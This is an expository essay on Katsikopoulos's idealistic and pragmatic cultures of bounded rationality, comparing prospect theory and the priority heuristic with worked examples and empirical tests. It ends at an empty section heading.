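# Katsikopoulos's Two Cultures of Bounded Rationality: Optimization and Heuristics

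## What the paper claims and where it comes from

Bounded rationality is decision making with limited information, time and computing power. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on theories of it since the 1950s without agreeing on what such a theory should look like. In *Bounded rationality*, the decision researcher Konstantinos Katsikopoulos (2014) argued that their work falls into two cultures. Researchers in the culture he calls idealistic keep the assumption that people choose the best option by some measure of value, and they adjust the measure until it fits what people do. Those in the pragmatic culture begin with observations of how people decide, and they model a decision as a simple rule that aims at a satisfactory outcome.

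To model a person who turns down an even chance of winning €20 or losing €10, an idealist looks for a measure of value that makes refusing the best choice. Under one such measure, a lost euro counts more than twice as much as a gained one. A pragmatist looks for the rule the person followed, which may be as short as "never bet if you could lose more than €5". Both models fit the refusal, but they may well predict different choices on the next bet.

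Katsikopoulos also attaches a story about human rationality to each culture. In the idealistic story, people systematically fall short of what they should do, while in the pragmatic one, they do well once they learn to use the right tool in the right situation. In their *Introduction* to the special issue that carried his paper, Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) summarize him as saying that these stories are general outlooks that no experiment could test.

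### The optimizing agent

The agent that the idealists adjust comes from expected utility theory. An option under risk is a list of consequences x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and a utility function u assigns a number to each consequence. The option's value is

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the agent takes the option with the highest V. If utility is simply money, the bet above is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, and the agent accepts it. Utility need not be money, though. Suppose u is the square root of a person's total wealth. Somebody who owns €20 still accepts (an expected utility of 4.74, against 4.47 for staying put), while somebody who owns €11 refuses (3.28 against 3.32).

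John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when such a function exists. Their result starts from axioms, which are conditions on preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives a version with three. The ordering axiom requires that the agent can compare any two options and that the comparisons are transitive, so if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R. The Archimedean axiom requires that when Q lies between P and R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. The independence axiom requires that mixing the same third option into P and Q, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. If an agent's preferences satisfy all three axioms, they match the ranking by V for some u.

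Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea violates transitivity. No set of numbers can represent those preferences, because the number for tea would have to be larger than itself. Such a person might also pay a cent for each swap to a preferred drink and, after three swaps, have the original drink and three cents less, which economists call a money pump. The axiom only covers preferences at a single moment, so someone who wants tea today and coffee tomorrow doesn't violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes foraging animals that get the most food by choosing non-transitively over time, because the options available now carry information about what will soon appear.

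None of the axioms involves any calculation by the agent. In 1953, Milton Friedman defended a method of predicting behaviour by assuming calculations that people may not perform. His example, in a passage from *Essays in Positive Economics* reprinted by Evonomics, is an expert billiard player whose shots an observer can predict by assuming that the player estimates every angle and solves the equations of motion at lightning speed. Nobody thinks players do this, but Friedman argued that an expert must have some way of reaching essentially the same result, or they would not be an expert. As-if optimization extends the argument to choice in general: people's behaviour matches the result of an optimization, whether or not anyone performs the calculation. An economist who holds this view can set psychology aside, and many did. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science,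 complained in his 1978 Nobel lecture that Friedman and other eminent economists had put the study of actual decision making outside their field. He said they left it free to develop so long as it claimed no "close kinship with genuine economic inquiry".

### Satisficing

Simon proposed his alternative in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he asked economists to take account of how decision makers simplify their picture of a situation so that they can do the computation. One of his examples was chess. To find the best move by the textbook method, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and Simon saw no reason to think everyday problems were any more tractable.

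His own rule, satisficing, is to choose an option that is good enough rather than the best one. The chooser sets a standard, or aspiration level, examines options one after another and takes the first that meets it. Suppose a flat hunter wants a rent below €900 and a commute under half an hour. If the first three flats fail and the fourth passes, the hunter takes the fourth, even if a later one would have been cheaper. If nothing passes for weeks, the hunter may lower the standard. Satisficing is a process model, meaning that it states how people search, when they stop and what they then choose. An as-if model does not include these steps, so evidence about the order in which somebody viewed flats cannot count for or against it.

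Simon gave different explanations at different times for why people satisfice. In 1957 he wrote that they do so because they "have not the wits to maximize", which makes satisficing a second-best for people who lack the ability to optimize. By 1968 he was arguing that uncertainty favours robust, adaptive procedures over optimization strategies that work well only in precisely known environments. On that view, even someone with plenty of computing power might do better without optimizing. Much of the later disagreement over his term comes from differing views about which explanation is more important.

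### Three readings of one term

Katsikopoulos (2024), in *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, distinguishes three readings of bounded rationality. He credits the distinction to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his research group, who drew it in 1999.

Most economists read bounded rationality as optimization under constraints, in which people choose the best option or procedure given the costs of information and computation. A car buyer, for instance, visits dealers until the expected gain from one more visit falls below its cost. George Stigler introduced this treatment of search in 1961. It lets economists keep their mathematics, but it gives the buyer a harder problem, because working out when to stop requires an estimate of what further search would bring. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed a related difficulty. Under the standard theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit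 of π should compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could include the cost of thinking, and he suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox.

The leading interpretation in psychology is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's heuristics-and-biases programme. On this view, people fall short of the optimum because they rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work well but sometimes produce systematic errors. In the best-known demonstration, participants read a description of a woman called Linda that suggests she is a feminist. Most then judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judged how closely Linda resembled each description and gave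 that as the probability.

The third reading of bounded rationality comes from Gigerenzer's group, which studies fast-and-frugal heuristics. These are decision rules that use few pieces of information and combine them in simple ways. Researchers in this programme treat such rules as a form of rationality that real organisms can achieve, and they ask in which environments each rule works.

Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, complains that Simon's term "bounded rationality" was taken over in two opposite senses, by economists to mean optimization and by psychologists who study bias to mean irrationality. Katsikopoulos describes these two readings as consistent with each other, which is more useful for understanding his 2014 paper. A researcher who calls a judgment irrational because it misses the optimum has to accept the optimum as the standard. Because the two readings share that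 standard, Katsikopoulos can reduce three readings of the term to two cultures.

### What "idealistic" covers

The idealistic culture includes more than optimization under constraints. In the 2014 paper, "idealistic" means a minimal departure from the standard optimizing agent, and a leading example is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. Prospect theory takes no account of the time or effort that thinking requires. Its agent still evaluates every consequence of every option and picks the option with the highest total, but with different functions. Value depends on gains and losses from a reference point instead of on total wealth, losses weigh more than gains, and a weighting function distorts the probabilities. If a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain (Tversky and Kahneman's own estimate in 1992), with value otherwise linear and probabilities undistorted,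 the bet from the beginning has a value of ½ × 20 − ½ × 2.25 × 10 = −1.25, so the agent refuses it. Performing the theory's full calculations would take more arithmetic than maximizing expected utility.

This also explains why Katsikopoulos counts Kahneman and Tversky's research, which made the word "heuristic" familiar in psychology, as the empirical basis of the culture that does not model decisions as heuristics. His reason is that they use heuristics to explain departures from a norm. In the Linda problem, for example, the laws of probability determine the right answer, and the heuristic explains why people give a different one. A modeller can use a catalogue of such departures to decide where to adjust the standard agent. Hortal (2025), in *Rationality wars*, collects passages that support this reading. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman reported a "sharp violation of Bayes' rule", the formula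 for updating probabilities on evidence, and in 1979 they called expected utility the normative model of decisions under risk while rejecting it as a description. Kahneman's later view, which Hortal also quotes, fits less well. He thought coherence was too demanding a benchmark, because people cannot achieve it, and too permissive, because it ignores things like regret.

Katsikopoulos warns that researchers do not sort neatly into his two cultures, and he gives Tversky as an example. Ten years before prospect theory, Tversky was studying methods of choice that violate transitivity, and he wrote that such a method might be better once one counts the effort of evaluating the options. In 1972 he proposed a process model, elimination by aspects, in which a person drops every option that lacks some desired feature, then moves to another feature, until one option remains. The labels therefore describe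 models, and sometimes papers, better than they describe people.

With that caution, these are the six differences in modelling that Katsikopoulos lists.

| | Idealistic culture | Pragmatic culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basis of models | Normative axioms | Empirical facts |
| 2. People's assumed goal | To optimize | To satisfice |
| 3. Psychological processes | Left out | Modelled |
| 4. Parameters | Free to vary | Fixed |
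| 5. Aim | Explanation | Prediction |
| 6. Models tested | From one culture | From both cultures |

### Breiman, Berlin and the special issue

Katsikopoulos modelled the paper on a famous polemic in statistics, Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Breiman had left academic probability theory for thirteen years of consulting and was dismayed by what he found when he returned. Statisticians in what he called the data modeling culture assume that a particular random process, such as a linear regression with noise, produced their data, and they check how well that model fits. Those in the algorithmic modeling culture treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases accurately. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first group and himself in the second.

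Breiman and Katsikopoulos both speak for a minority that judges models by prediction and accuses the majority of being too attached to its assumptions. But the parallel is misleading in one respect, because a central ambition of the pragmatists is to describe what happens inside the black box, which Breiman's algorithmic modelers do not try to do. On that point Friedman, with his billiard player example, is closer to Breiman than Katsikopoulos is.

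Like Breiman, Katsikopoulos wrote as a participant. When the paper appeared, he belonged to Gigerenzer's group, the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The institute's own report presents the centre's programme as an alternative to "the dominant optimization paradigm". This background is relevant to the table above, where some entries, especially the last, amount to criticisms that an idealist might not accept. However, he has not confined his own modelling to one side. Katsikopoulos (2023), in *Cognitive operations*, shows how to build both optimization and heuristic models and how to compare them.

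The editors of the special issue, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, instead divide the field into three programmes, the familiar heuristics-and-biases and fast-and-frugal heuristics, and a third they name "heuristics and revealed preference". In this third programme, economists such as Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti describe heuristics by axioms on choices. In one of their models, a diner first settles on a type of cuisine, say Mexican, and then picks the best restaurant of that type. Manzini and Mariotti proved that anyone who chooses in this way satisfies a weakened consistency axiom. Roughly, if the diner picks restaurant A over B when only those two are available, and picks A again from a long list, then the diner cannot pick B from a shorter list that contains both. An experimenter who observed a diner making the first two choices and then picking B would have refuted the model.

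Katsikopoulos does not discuss this programme explicitly, and it fits his division badly. Its models describe a two-stage mental procedure, as a pragmatist would want, but axioms define what counts as evidence for them. At least one quite different heuristic satisfies the same axiom, so we cannot tell from choices alone which of the two a person used. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues judge the programme closer in spirit to the idealistic side. They also suspect that Gigerenzer's school would not call its models process models, because Manzini and Mariotti offer no direct evidence that diners think in those two stages.

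## How each culture builds a model of a decision

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky reported that four in five people chose 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure, about a month's income for a family, over an 80% chance of 4,000. Of the same people, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Each culture has a model that yields both majority choices, and the two models illustrate the first four rows of Katsikopoulos's table.

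Expected utility cannot yield both. Its scale has no natural zero, so we can set u(0) = 0. Anyone who prefers the sure 3,000 then has

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

and anyone who prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 has

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Multiplying the last line by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the line before it. Changing the shape of the utility function doesn't remove the contradiction, because it comes from the independence axiom. Suppose people had only a 25% chance of choosing between the sure 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000, and otherwise got nothing. Their options would then be a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Under the axiom, adding the same chance of getting nothing to both options never reverses a preference, but for many people it did.

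### Prospect theory

An idealist keeps the multiplying and adding and changes the functions. For a single prize x with probability p, prospect theory replaces p × u(x) with w(p) × v(x), where

v(x) = x^α and w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and γ at 0.61 for gains. Those estimates give the following results for the four options.

| Option | Weight w(p) | Value v(x) | Product |
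|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.607 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.291 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.261 | 1,478 | 386 |

The agent takes the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000, as most people did. These choices result almost entirely from the weighting function. A fall from certainty to 80% reduces the weight by 39%, and a fall from 25% to 20% reduces it by only 10%, whereas in expected utility each fall reduces it by exactly 20%. If γ stays at 0.61, any α between about 0.38 and 1.73 gives the same two choices. With α = 0.3, the agent would switch to the 25% chance of 3,000, and with γ = 1 the model becomes expected utility.

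So α and γ are free parameters, and the full 1992 theory has five. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2008) object in *One-reason decision-making* that values fitted to one set of choices don't carry over to others. For instance, two well-known sets of estimates from the 1990s imply that nobody buys lottery tickets or insurance.

The table's first row, which lists normative axioms as the basis of idealistic models, only partly applies here. Tversky and Kahneman got the shapes of both functions from experiments, but they took the framework from the axiomatic theory: each option gets one number, and the option with the highest number is chosen. Kahneman later described the aim as finding "the minimal set of modifications of expected utility theory" that would describe choices between simple gambles.

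### The priority heuristic

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, gave up the frame as well. In their model, a person who faces two gambles with only gains goes through up to three comparisons:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble where the minimum is less likely.
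3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

When the choice is between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, the minimum gains are 3,000 and 0. The model compares the difference of 3,000 with a tenth of 4,000, which it rounds from 400 to 500 because it assumes people think in powers of ten and their halves and doubles. The difference is much larger than 500, so the person takes the sure money without considering any probability. When the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, both minimum gains are 0. The probabilities of getting nothing, 75% and 80%, are too close to determine the choice, so the person chooses the gamble with the larger prize.

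Brandstätter and colleagues set the order and the thresholds before testing the model. A gamble with two outcomes has four attributes, but the two probabilities sum to one, so only three attributes need ordering, which gives six possible orders. Earlier studies suggested that people care more about outcomes than about probabilities and that they try to avoid the worst outcome, which left two orders. To decide between them, Brandstätter and colleagues gave 41 students in Linz gambles with equal minimum gains, such as a 50% chance of €500 against a 10% chance of €2,500. On average, 81% chose the gamble with the better chance of winning something, so the order became minimum gain, probability, then maximum gain. The threshold of one tenth comes from the decimal number system. They call it a "first, crude estimate", but refuse to fit it to choices until somebody can measure people's thresholds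 independently.

The goal differs too. It resembles Simon's satisficing, but a person using the priority heuristic stops at a good enough reason, rather than at a good enough option as Simon's flat hunter does. If no reason passes the threshold, the person takes the bigger prize.

Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer distinguish the two cultures more precisely than the 2014 table does. Expected value theory assumes that people value each option separately, use all the information, let a strength on one attribute make up for a weakness on another, and take probabilities and amounts of money at face value. Expected utility theory and prospect theory drop only the last of these assumptions, while the priority heuristic drops all but the last.

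A person who uses the priority heuristic can have circular preferences. This can happen with a 49% chance of €300, a 55% chance of €250 and a 60% chance of €200. The chances of getting nothing differ by 6 points between the first two gambles and by 5 points between the last two. These differences are too small to decide the choice, so the person prefers the larger prize in each pair. The first and last gambles differ by 11 points, which is enough for the person to prefer the 60% chance of €200 to the 49% chance of €300. Prospect theory cannot produce this cycle because it gives each gamble a fixed value. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer do not consider the cycle irrational, since thresholds in the human senses produce the same effect.

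### What makes a model a process model

The priority heuristic is mostly an ordered series of steps, while prospect theory's formula has no order, which is the difference in the table's third row. But the steps leave out part of the process. To know whether two minimum gains differ by a tenth of the maximum, a person must already have looked at the maximum, and Brandstätter and colleagues do assume that people screen everything once before they begin. The heuristic also applies only to hard choices. If one gamble's expected value is more than about twice the other's, people supposedly see the answer without going through the steps. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer argue that this doesn't require multiplying, since anyone can tell that 71 × 11 is more than 18 × 13 without working out either product, probably by ignoring the two numbers that are close. That is plausible, but it means that another,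 mostly unmodelled process determines when people use the steps.

Researchers also disagree about what evidence a process model needs, and Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues describe three positions. Some economists accept only choices as evidence. Manzini and Mariotti give choices priority but allow brain data or verbal reports to distinguish models that predict the same choices. Gigerenzer's school gives choices no special status. Economists who characterize heuristics by axioms have also complained that the psychologists' models are too vague for choices to refute. That complaint may apply to other heuristics, but it doesn't apply to the priority heuristic, which predicts each choice outright. Expected utility implies only that someone who takes the sure 3,000 must also take the 25% chance of 3,000.

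If everyone used the priority heuristic, everyone would have taken the sure 3,000, but one person in five did not. People also change their answers when they see the same gamble twice. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2024), in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, therefore propose leaving a heuristic's steps without parameters but adding an error mechanism with one free parameter, so that the heuristic gives the probability of each choice. Hertwig is one of the priority heuristic's inventors, so the table's fourth row, which contrasts free with fixed parameters, no longer describes the heuristics side exactly.

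### Dividing a sum of money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, both get nothing. Two people who care only about money would settle on the smallest possible offer, but real responders often reject small ones.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, Katsikopoulos's idealistic example, explains this by adding two terms to the utility function. Each player dislikes having less than the other, with a strength a (envy), and dislikes having more, with a strength b (guilt). For an offered share p below one half, the gap between the players is 1 − 2p, so if the responder accepts, the utilities are

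responder: p − a(1 − 2p)
proposer: (1 − p) − b(1 − 2p)

If the responder rejects the offer, both players get 0. The responder therefore accepts only if p(1 + 2a) is at least a, which means p must be at least a/(1 + 2a). With a = 0.75, the threshold is 0.75/2.5 = 0.3, so out of €10 this responder accepts €3 and refuses €2.

We can also solve the formula for a, which gives a = t/(1 − 2t) for a responder whose threshold is t. A threshold of 0.4 needs a = 2, and one of 0.45 needs a = 4.5. Some value of a fits any threshold below one half. But the model can't fit, for example, a responder who accepts 20% and rejects 30%, or one who rejects an equal split.

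The proposer's utility rearranges to (1 − b) + p(2b − 1). If b is above one half, utility rises with p, and the best offer is an equal split. If b is below one half, utility falls with p, and a proposer who knows a offers exactly the responder's threshold. With €10 to divide and a responder whose a is 0.75, a proposer with b = 0.25 gets 7 − 0.25 × 4 = 6 from keeping €7 and 5 from an equal split, and so offers €3. With b = 0.6, keeping €7 is worth 4.6, so the proposer splits equally. At exactly one half, every offer from the threshold to the equal split is equally good. A small change in b across one half can thus move the offer directly from €3 to €5.

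The pragmatic alternative is a toolbox of fixed rules. A proposer may divide the money equally. For responders, Hertwig, Urs Fischbacher and Adrian Bruhin used short decision trees in a version of the ultimatum game where the proposer picks one of two given splits. Roughly, the responder rejects an offer of nothing, accepts a share at least as large as the proposer's, and otherwise accepts only if the other split would have been worse for the responder. Decisions that require more of these checks should take longer, so experimenters can also test the trees by measuring response times.

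Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on the final amounts, so it leaves out the question about the other split. But that split affects how people respond. In a 2003 experiment by Armin Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 44% of responders rejected a split of 8 to 2 when the proposer could have chosen 5 to 5, but only 9% did when the alternative was 10 to 0. An idealist can add a term for the proposer's intentions, and economists have built such models.

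A toolbox of fixed trees is still flexible, because different people use different trees and the researcher must work out who uses which. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig acknowledge that this requires data. But as long as the toolbox stays small, choosing a tree for each responder gives the researcher less freedom to fit the data than choosing a number a for each.

### The case for keeping optimization

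Harstad and Selten (2013) wrote in *Bounded-Rationality Models* that alternatives to optimization had made little headway in economics. This was a considerable concession, because the economist Reinhard Selten worked with Gigerenzer's group. He and Harstad thought experiments had seriously challenged the assumption that people optimize, but they credited the standard theory with continuing advantages, including its range of application, a coherence that makes it easy to teach, and its conclusions about efficiency.

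Matthew Rabin replied in *Incorporating Limited Rationality into Economics* that optimization models can incorporate psychologists' findings while keeping the breadth and precision of the older theory. In *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, Rabin (2013) proposed that a new model should include the existing one as a parameter value and apply wherever the existing one does. Both idealistic models above do this. Prospect theory becomes expected utility when γ = 1, and Fehr and Schmidt's players care only about money when a = b = 0, so an economist can estimate how far people depart from the standard case. No setting turns the priority heuristic into expected utility. It also applies to far fewer choices. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer leave out gambles that mix gains and losses, so their version doesn't predict whether a person would accept an even chance of winning €20 or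 losing €10.

I would give more weight to breadth than to the special case, but breadth matters only if the parameters stay the same across games. If fitting the same person requires a = 0.75 in one game and a = 2 in the next, the model covers both games without linking them.

Crawford (2013), in *Boundedly Rational versus Optimization-Based Models of Strategic Thinking and Learning in Games*, examined Harstad and Selten's own examples and found that most of the models retained elements of optimization. Crawford concluded that improving optimization models would be more productive than abandoning them. This argument depends on a broad definition, under which a model is optimization-based if people act "as if to optimize something".

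Stahl (2014), in *Boundedly-Rational vs. Optimization-Based Behavior*, proved that every well-defined rule of behaviour counts as optimization. Suppose somebody takes the sure 3,000 with probability 0.8 and the gamble with probability 0.2. A modeller can give each option the logarithm of its probability as its "utility", −0.22 and −1.61. A standard model of a maximizer who makes random errors then returns 0.8 and 0.2. This works for any rule, including the priority heuristic, but the utilities may change with every new situation, so they predict nothing that the rule did not already predict. Stahl adds that they don't measure anyone's welfare. For optimization to rule out any behaviour, a modeller has to restrict the utility function in advance, for example by holding it constant from one choice to the next.

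Don Ross defends the standard agent on different grounds. His *Psychological versus economic models of bounded rationality* (2014) argues that most economists study markets and care about individual decisions only where these affect the market. The limits on people's rationality in a market come largely from its institutions and the information it provides, which vary from one market to another. He therefore expects that economists will never adopt a general model of bounded rationality. A pragmatist could accept much of this, since fast-and-frugal heuristics are designed for particular environments. As Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues reconstruct the argument, its weak point is the premise that market theory would look much the same with boundedly rational individuals in it. Even if that premise is true, it doesn't help explain how a particular person chooses.

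### Models on both sides of the line

Some work fits neither column of the table. In 2014, the same year as the two-cultures paper, Mareike Drechsler, Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer published axioms that characterize the priority heuristic. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer had already proved which of the standard axioms it satisfies and when it violates the others. Pragmatists therefore use axioms too. Here they started with a rule drawn from evidence and worked out its axioms afterwards, without treating them as requirements of rationality.

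Resource-rational analysis is a harder case. Its models consist of heuristics, but researchers find the heuristics by optimizing. As *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) sets out the idea, the rule a person should use is the one that maximizes

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and effort

among all the rules that the person's brain can carry out. Suppose that inspecting all 24 payoffs in a table earns 60 points on average, and inspecting only the 6 most likely ones earns 50. If each look costs 1 point, the short inspection wins by 44 to 36. If a look costs a quarter of a point, the full inspection wins by 54 to 48.5.

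Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, did this on a large scale. Their 2,368 participants chose among six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. Participants could see the probabilities but had to pay to uncover each payoff. The researchers varied the stakes, the fee and how unequal the probabilities were across fifty conditions, and used a machine-learning algorithm to search for the best way to look up payoffs in each. The algorithm found two familiar strategies, which were to inspect nearly everything and to check only the most likely outcome of each gamble, a form of the heuristic Take The Best. It also found rules that researchers had overlooked. One of these, which combines Take The Best with satisficing, is to check the most likely outcome of one gamble after another and stop at the first payoff that is high enough.

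People used all of these, and they mostly shifted between them as the algorithm did. When the stakes rose, for example, they relied less on the most frugal rule. They adapted less well when the outcomes were about equally likely, and often picked a gamble at random. The published version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), keeps the conclusion that people generally use their limited resources well but don't fully exploit the structure of the environment. Krueger and colleagues don't report the priority heuristic among the rules, but this is weak evidence against it because all six gambles shared the same four probabilities, and its inventors designed it for pairs of gambles with different ones.

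This work is pragmatic by the table's third row, since the models state how people search and when they stop. It is idealistic by the second row, because the standard is an optimum. Its classification by the fourth row depends on the application. For example, a related model in *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* (2024) multiplies the cost of thinking by a weight δ, and fitting δ to each person reintroduces a free parameter.

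One reply from the heuristics side is that finding the best procedure can be harder than making the original choice, the same problem that Stigler's car buyer faced. A defender can answer that the researcher does the optimizing, and that people may arrive at the same rule by learning. The pragmatists don't object to optimality as such, since Katsikopoulos himself has proved that rules like Take The Best are optimal under certain conditions. Their stronger point is about what the researcher has to know. Krueger and colleagues could calculate the best rule because they had set the fee for each look and the distribution of the payoffs themselves, but nobody knows the equivalent figures for someone looking for a flat.

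## How the models are tested and which predict better

Kahneman and Tversky knew that most people take the sure 3,000 and built their theory to yield that choice, so the choice is weak evidence for the theory. In the fifth row of his table, Katsikopoulos describes idealists as using models to explain known facts and pragmatists as using them to predict new ones. In the sixth row, idealists test only idealistic models, while pragmatists test models from both cultures.

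### Fit and prediction

In *Logical versus Historical Theories of Confirmation* (1974), the philosopher Alan Musgrave distinguished three views of when a fact is new enough to support a theory. The strictest requires that nobody knew the fact when the theory appeared. The second allows known facts if the theorist did not use them to build the theory. On the third, a fact supports a theory if the theory it is meant to replace does not predict that fact. The choices of the sure 3,000 and the 20% chance of 4,000 together support prospect theory only on the third view, because expected utility theory rules out that pair of choices.

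Free parameters matter most on the second view, because fitting a parameter to a fact uses that fact. Suppose 60% of people would accept a certain bet whether the stake is €1, €2, €3 or €4. A researcher asks ten people at each of the first three stakes, and by chance 5, 7 and 6 accept. A rule that always predicts 6 acceptances is off by one at two of these stakes. A parabola, which has three free parameters, fits all three results exactly, but it bends so sharply that it predicts 2 acceptances at €4, where the researcher should expect 6. The parabola has fitted chance variation in who was asked, which statisticians call overfitting.

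The remedy is out-of-sample prediction, testing a model on data that nobody used to build or fit it. More data also help. With a thousand people at each stake, the counts might be 595, 607 and 601. The parabola would then predict 577 at €4, an error of about 2 percentage points instead of 40. But if acceptance fell as stakes rose, no amount of data would correct the fixed rule.

### The 2006 contest

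Brandstätter and colleagues tested the priority heuristic on 260 choice problems from four published data sets. They compared it with ten older heuristics and three modifications of expected utility. Two of the modifications were the 1992 version of prospect theory and security-potential/aspiration theory, which also considers the chance of reaching a target. The third was Michael Birnbaum's TAX model, in which an outcome gains weight if the description splits it into two. To prevent these three from overfitting, the researchers applied parameters estimated on one data set to another. For each model, they counted the problems in which it predicted the majority choice.

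| Data set | Problems | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, predicting | Prospect theory, fitted | Security-potential/aspiration | TAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky 1979 | 14 | 100% | 64% | – | 36% | 71% |
| Lopes and Oden 1999 | 90 | 87% | 73% | 87% | – | 63% |
| Tversky and Kahneman 1992 | 56 | 89% | 79% | 91% | 73% | – |
| Erev and colleagues 2002 | 100 | 85% | 82% | 99% | 88% | 74% |
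| All | 260 | 87% | 77% | – | 79% | 69% |

Most of the older heuristics did no better than guessing. Prospect theory's two columns show how much the type of test matters. With parameters fitted to the same choices, it equalled or beat the priority heuristic on all three sets where a fit was available. With borrowed parameters, its average score was lower than the priority heuristic's on every set. Its score also depended on which parameters were borrowed. On the 14 problems from 1979, three sets of estimates gave scores of 50%, 64% and 71%.

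All four data sets were older than the heuristic, so none of these tests counts as prediction on Musgrave's strictest view. In *Postscript* (2008), Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig explain that by prediction they mean a test with fixed parameters, whatever the age of the data. That is close to Musgrave's second view, and they had taken the order of reasons and the thresholds from other evidence. But some of the problems were already famous, and a designer who knows the results can discard rules that don't match them, even without fitting any parameters.

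On the third view, the best evidence for the priority heuristic is a cycle that Tversky reported in 1969. His five gambles ran from a 29% chance of $5 to a 46% chance of $4. Participants usually chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but they chose the smaller prize in 63% of choices between the two extremes. The priority heuristic produces this cycle, which is impossible under prospect theory. However, Birnbaum (2008) reports in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic* that such cycles have been rare when the analysis allows for random errors.

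### Choices the heuristic gets wrong

Birnbaum also ran new experiments, with 167 students who made each choice twice. One choice was between these gambles:

- a 90% chance of $100, otherwise $5
- a 90% chance of $50, otherwise $20

The minimum gains differ by $15, more than a tenth of the largest prize, $100, so a person using the priority heuristic takes the second gamble. Only 33 students chose it both times, while 99 chose the first gamble both times. The expected values are $90.50 and $47, a ratio just under two, so the heuristic is supposed to apply to this choice. When Birnbaum cut the chance of the larger prize in both gambles from 90% to 10%, most students switched to the second gamble. A person who decides by the minimum gain should not react to that change.

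Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, found the same kind of influence by varying each of the heuristic's steps separately. In half of the choices, the minimum gains differed by a seventh of the largest prize, enough for the heuristic to predict the safer gamble. But the 50 participants took the riskier one 61% of the time when its probabilities were slightly better, and 88% of the time when they were much better. Overall, the heuristic predicted 53% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Restricting the analysis to gambles with nearly equal expected values did not improve its accuracy. The participants were imagining bets on horses, without real prizes, but they agreed with one another far too much to have been answering at random.

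How can a rule score 87% in one study and 53% in another? Hilbig (2008), in *One-reason decision making in risky choice*, offers an explanation. In many pairs of gambles, the one with the better minimum also has the better probabilities or the higher expected value, so somebody who weighs everything together will agree with the heuristic by accident. Hilbig therefore chose pairs in which none, one, two or all three of the other considerations pointed the same way as the heuristic. An example of the first kind is:

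- a 40% chance of 4,000, otherwise 1,200
- a 50% chance of 3,150, otherwise 950

The minimum gains are too close to decide, so the heuristic selects the second gamble for its better probabilities, even though the first has a higher minimum, maximum and expected value. Among 41 participants, agreement with the heuristic was 19% when no other consideration supported its choice, 39% when one did, and 96% when two or three did. Agreement averaged 63%, which on its own would have looked like moderate success.

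People may consult the reasons in different orders, so Hilbig tried all six orders on each participant. The original order fitted best for only one of the 41. Even with each person's best-fitting order, agreement with the model's predictions rose from 27% to 96% as more of the other considerations supported the predicted choice.

These failures do not restore prospect theory. In another of Birnbaum's tests, students chose twice between a riskier and a safer urn of 100 tickets:

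| | Riskier urn | Safer urn |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 60 tickets for $92, 10 for $90, 30 for $7 | 80 for $66, 10 for $8, 10 for $7 |
| Second choice | 70 for $92, 20 for $8, 10 for $7 | 70 for $66, 10 for $63, 20 for $7 |

The riskier urn is better in the second choice than in the first, and the safer urn is worse, so anyone who takes the riskier urn the first time should take it again. Prospect theory implies this whatever its parameters. Birnbaum estimates that 62% of the students really did switch to the safer urn. The TAX model, with parameters from earlier research, predicted the switch because the safer urn in the second choice splits its good outcome between two groups of tickets. Birnbaum invented TAX and designed the test to separate it from its rivals, but the result still counts against both models that usually represent the two cultures.

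### Switching between heuristics

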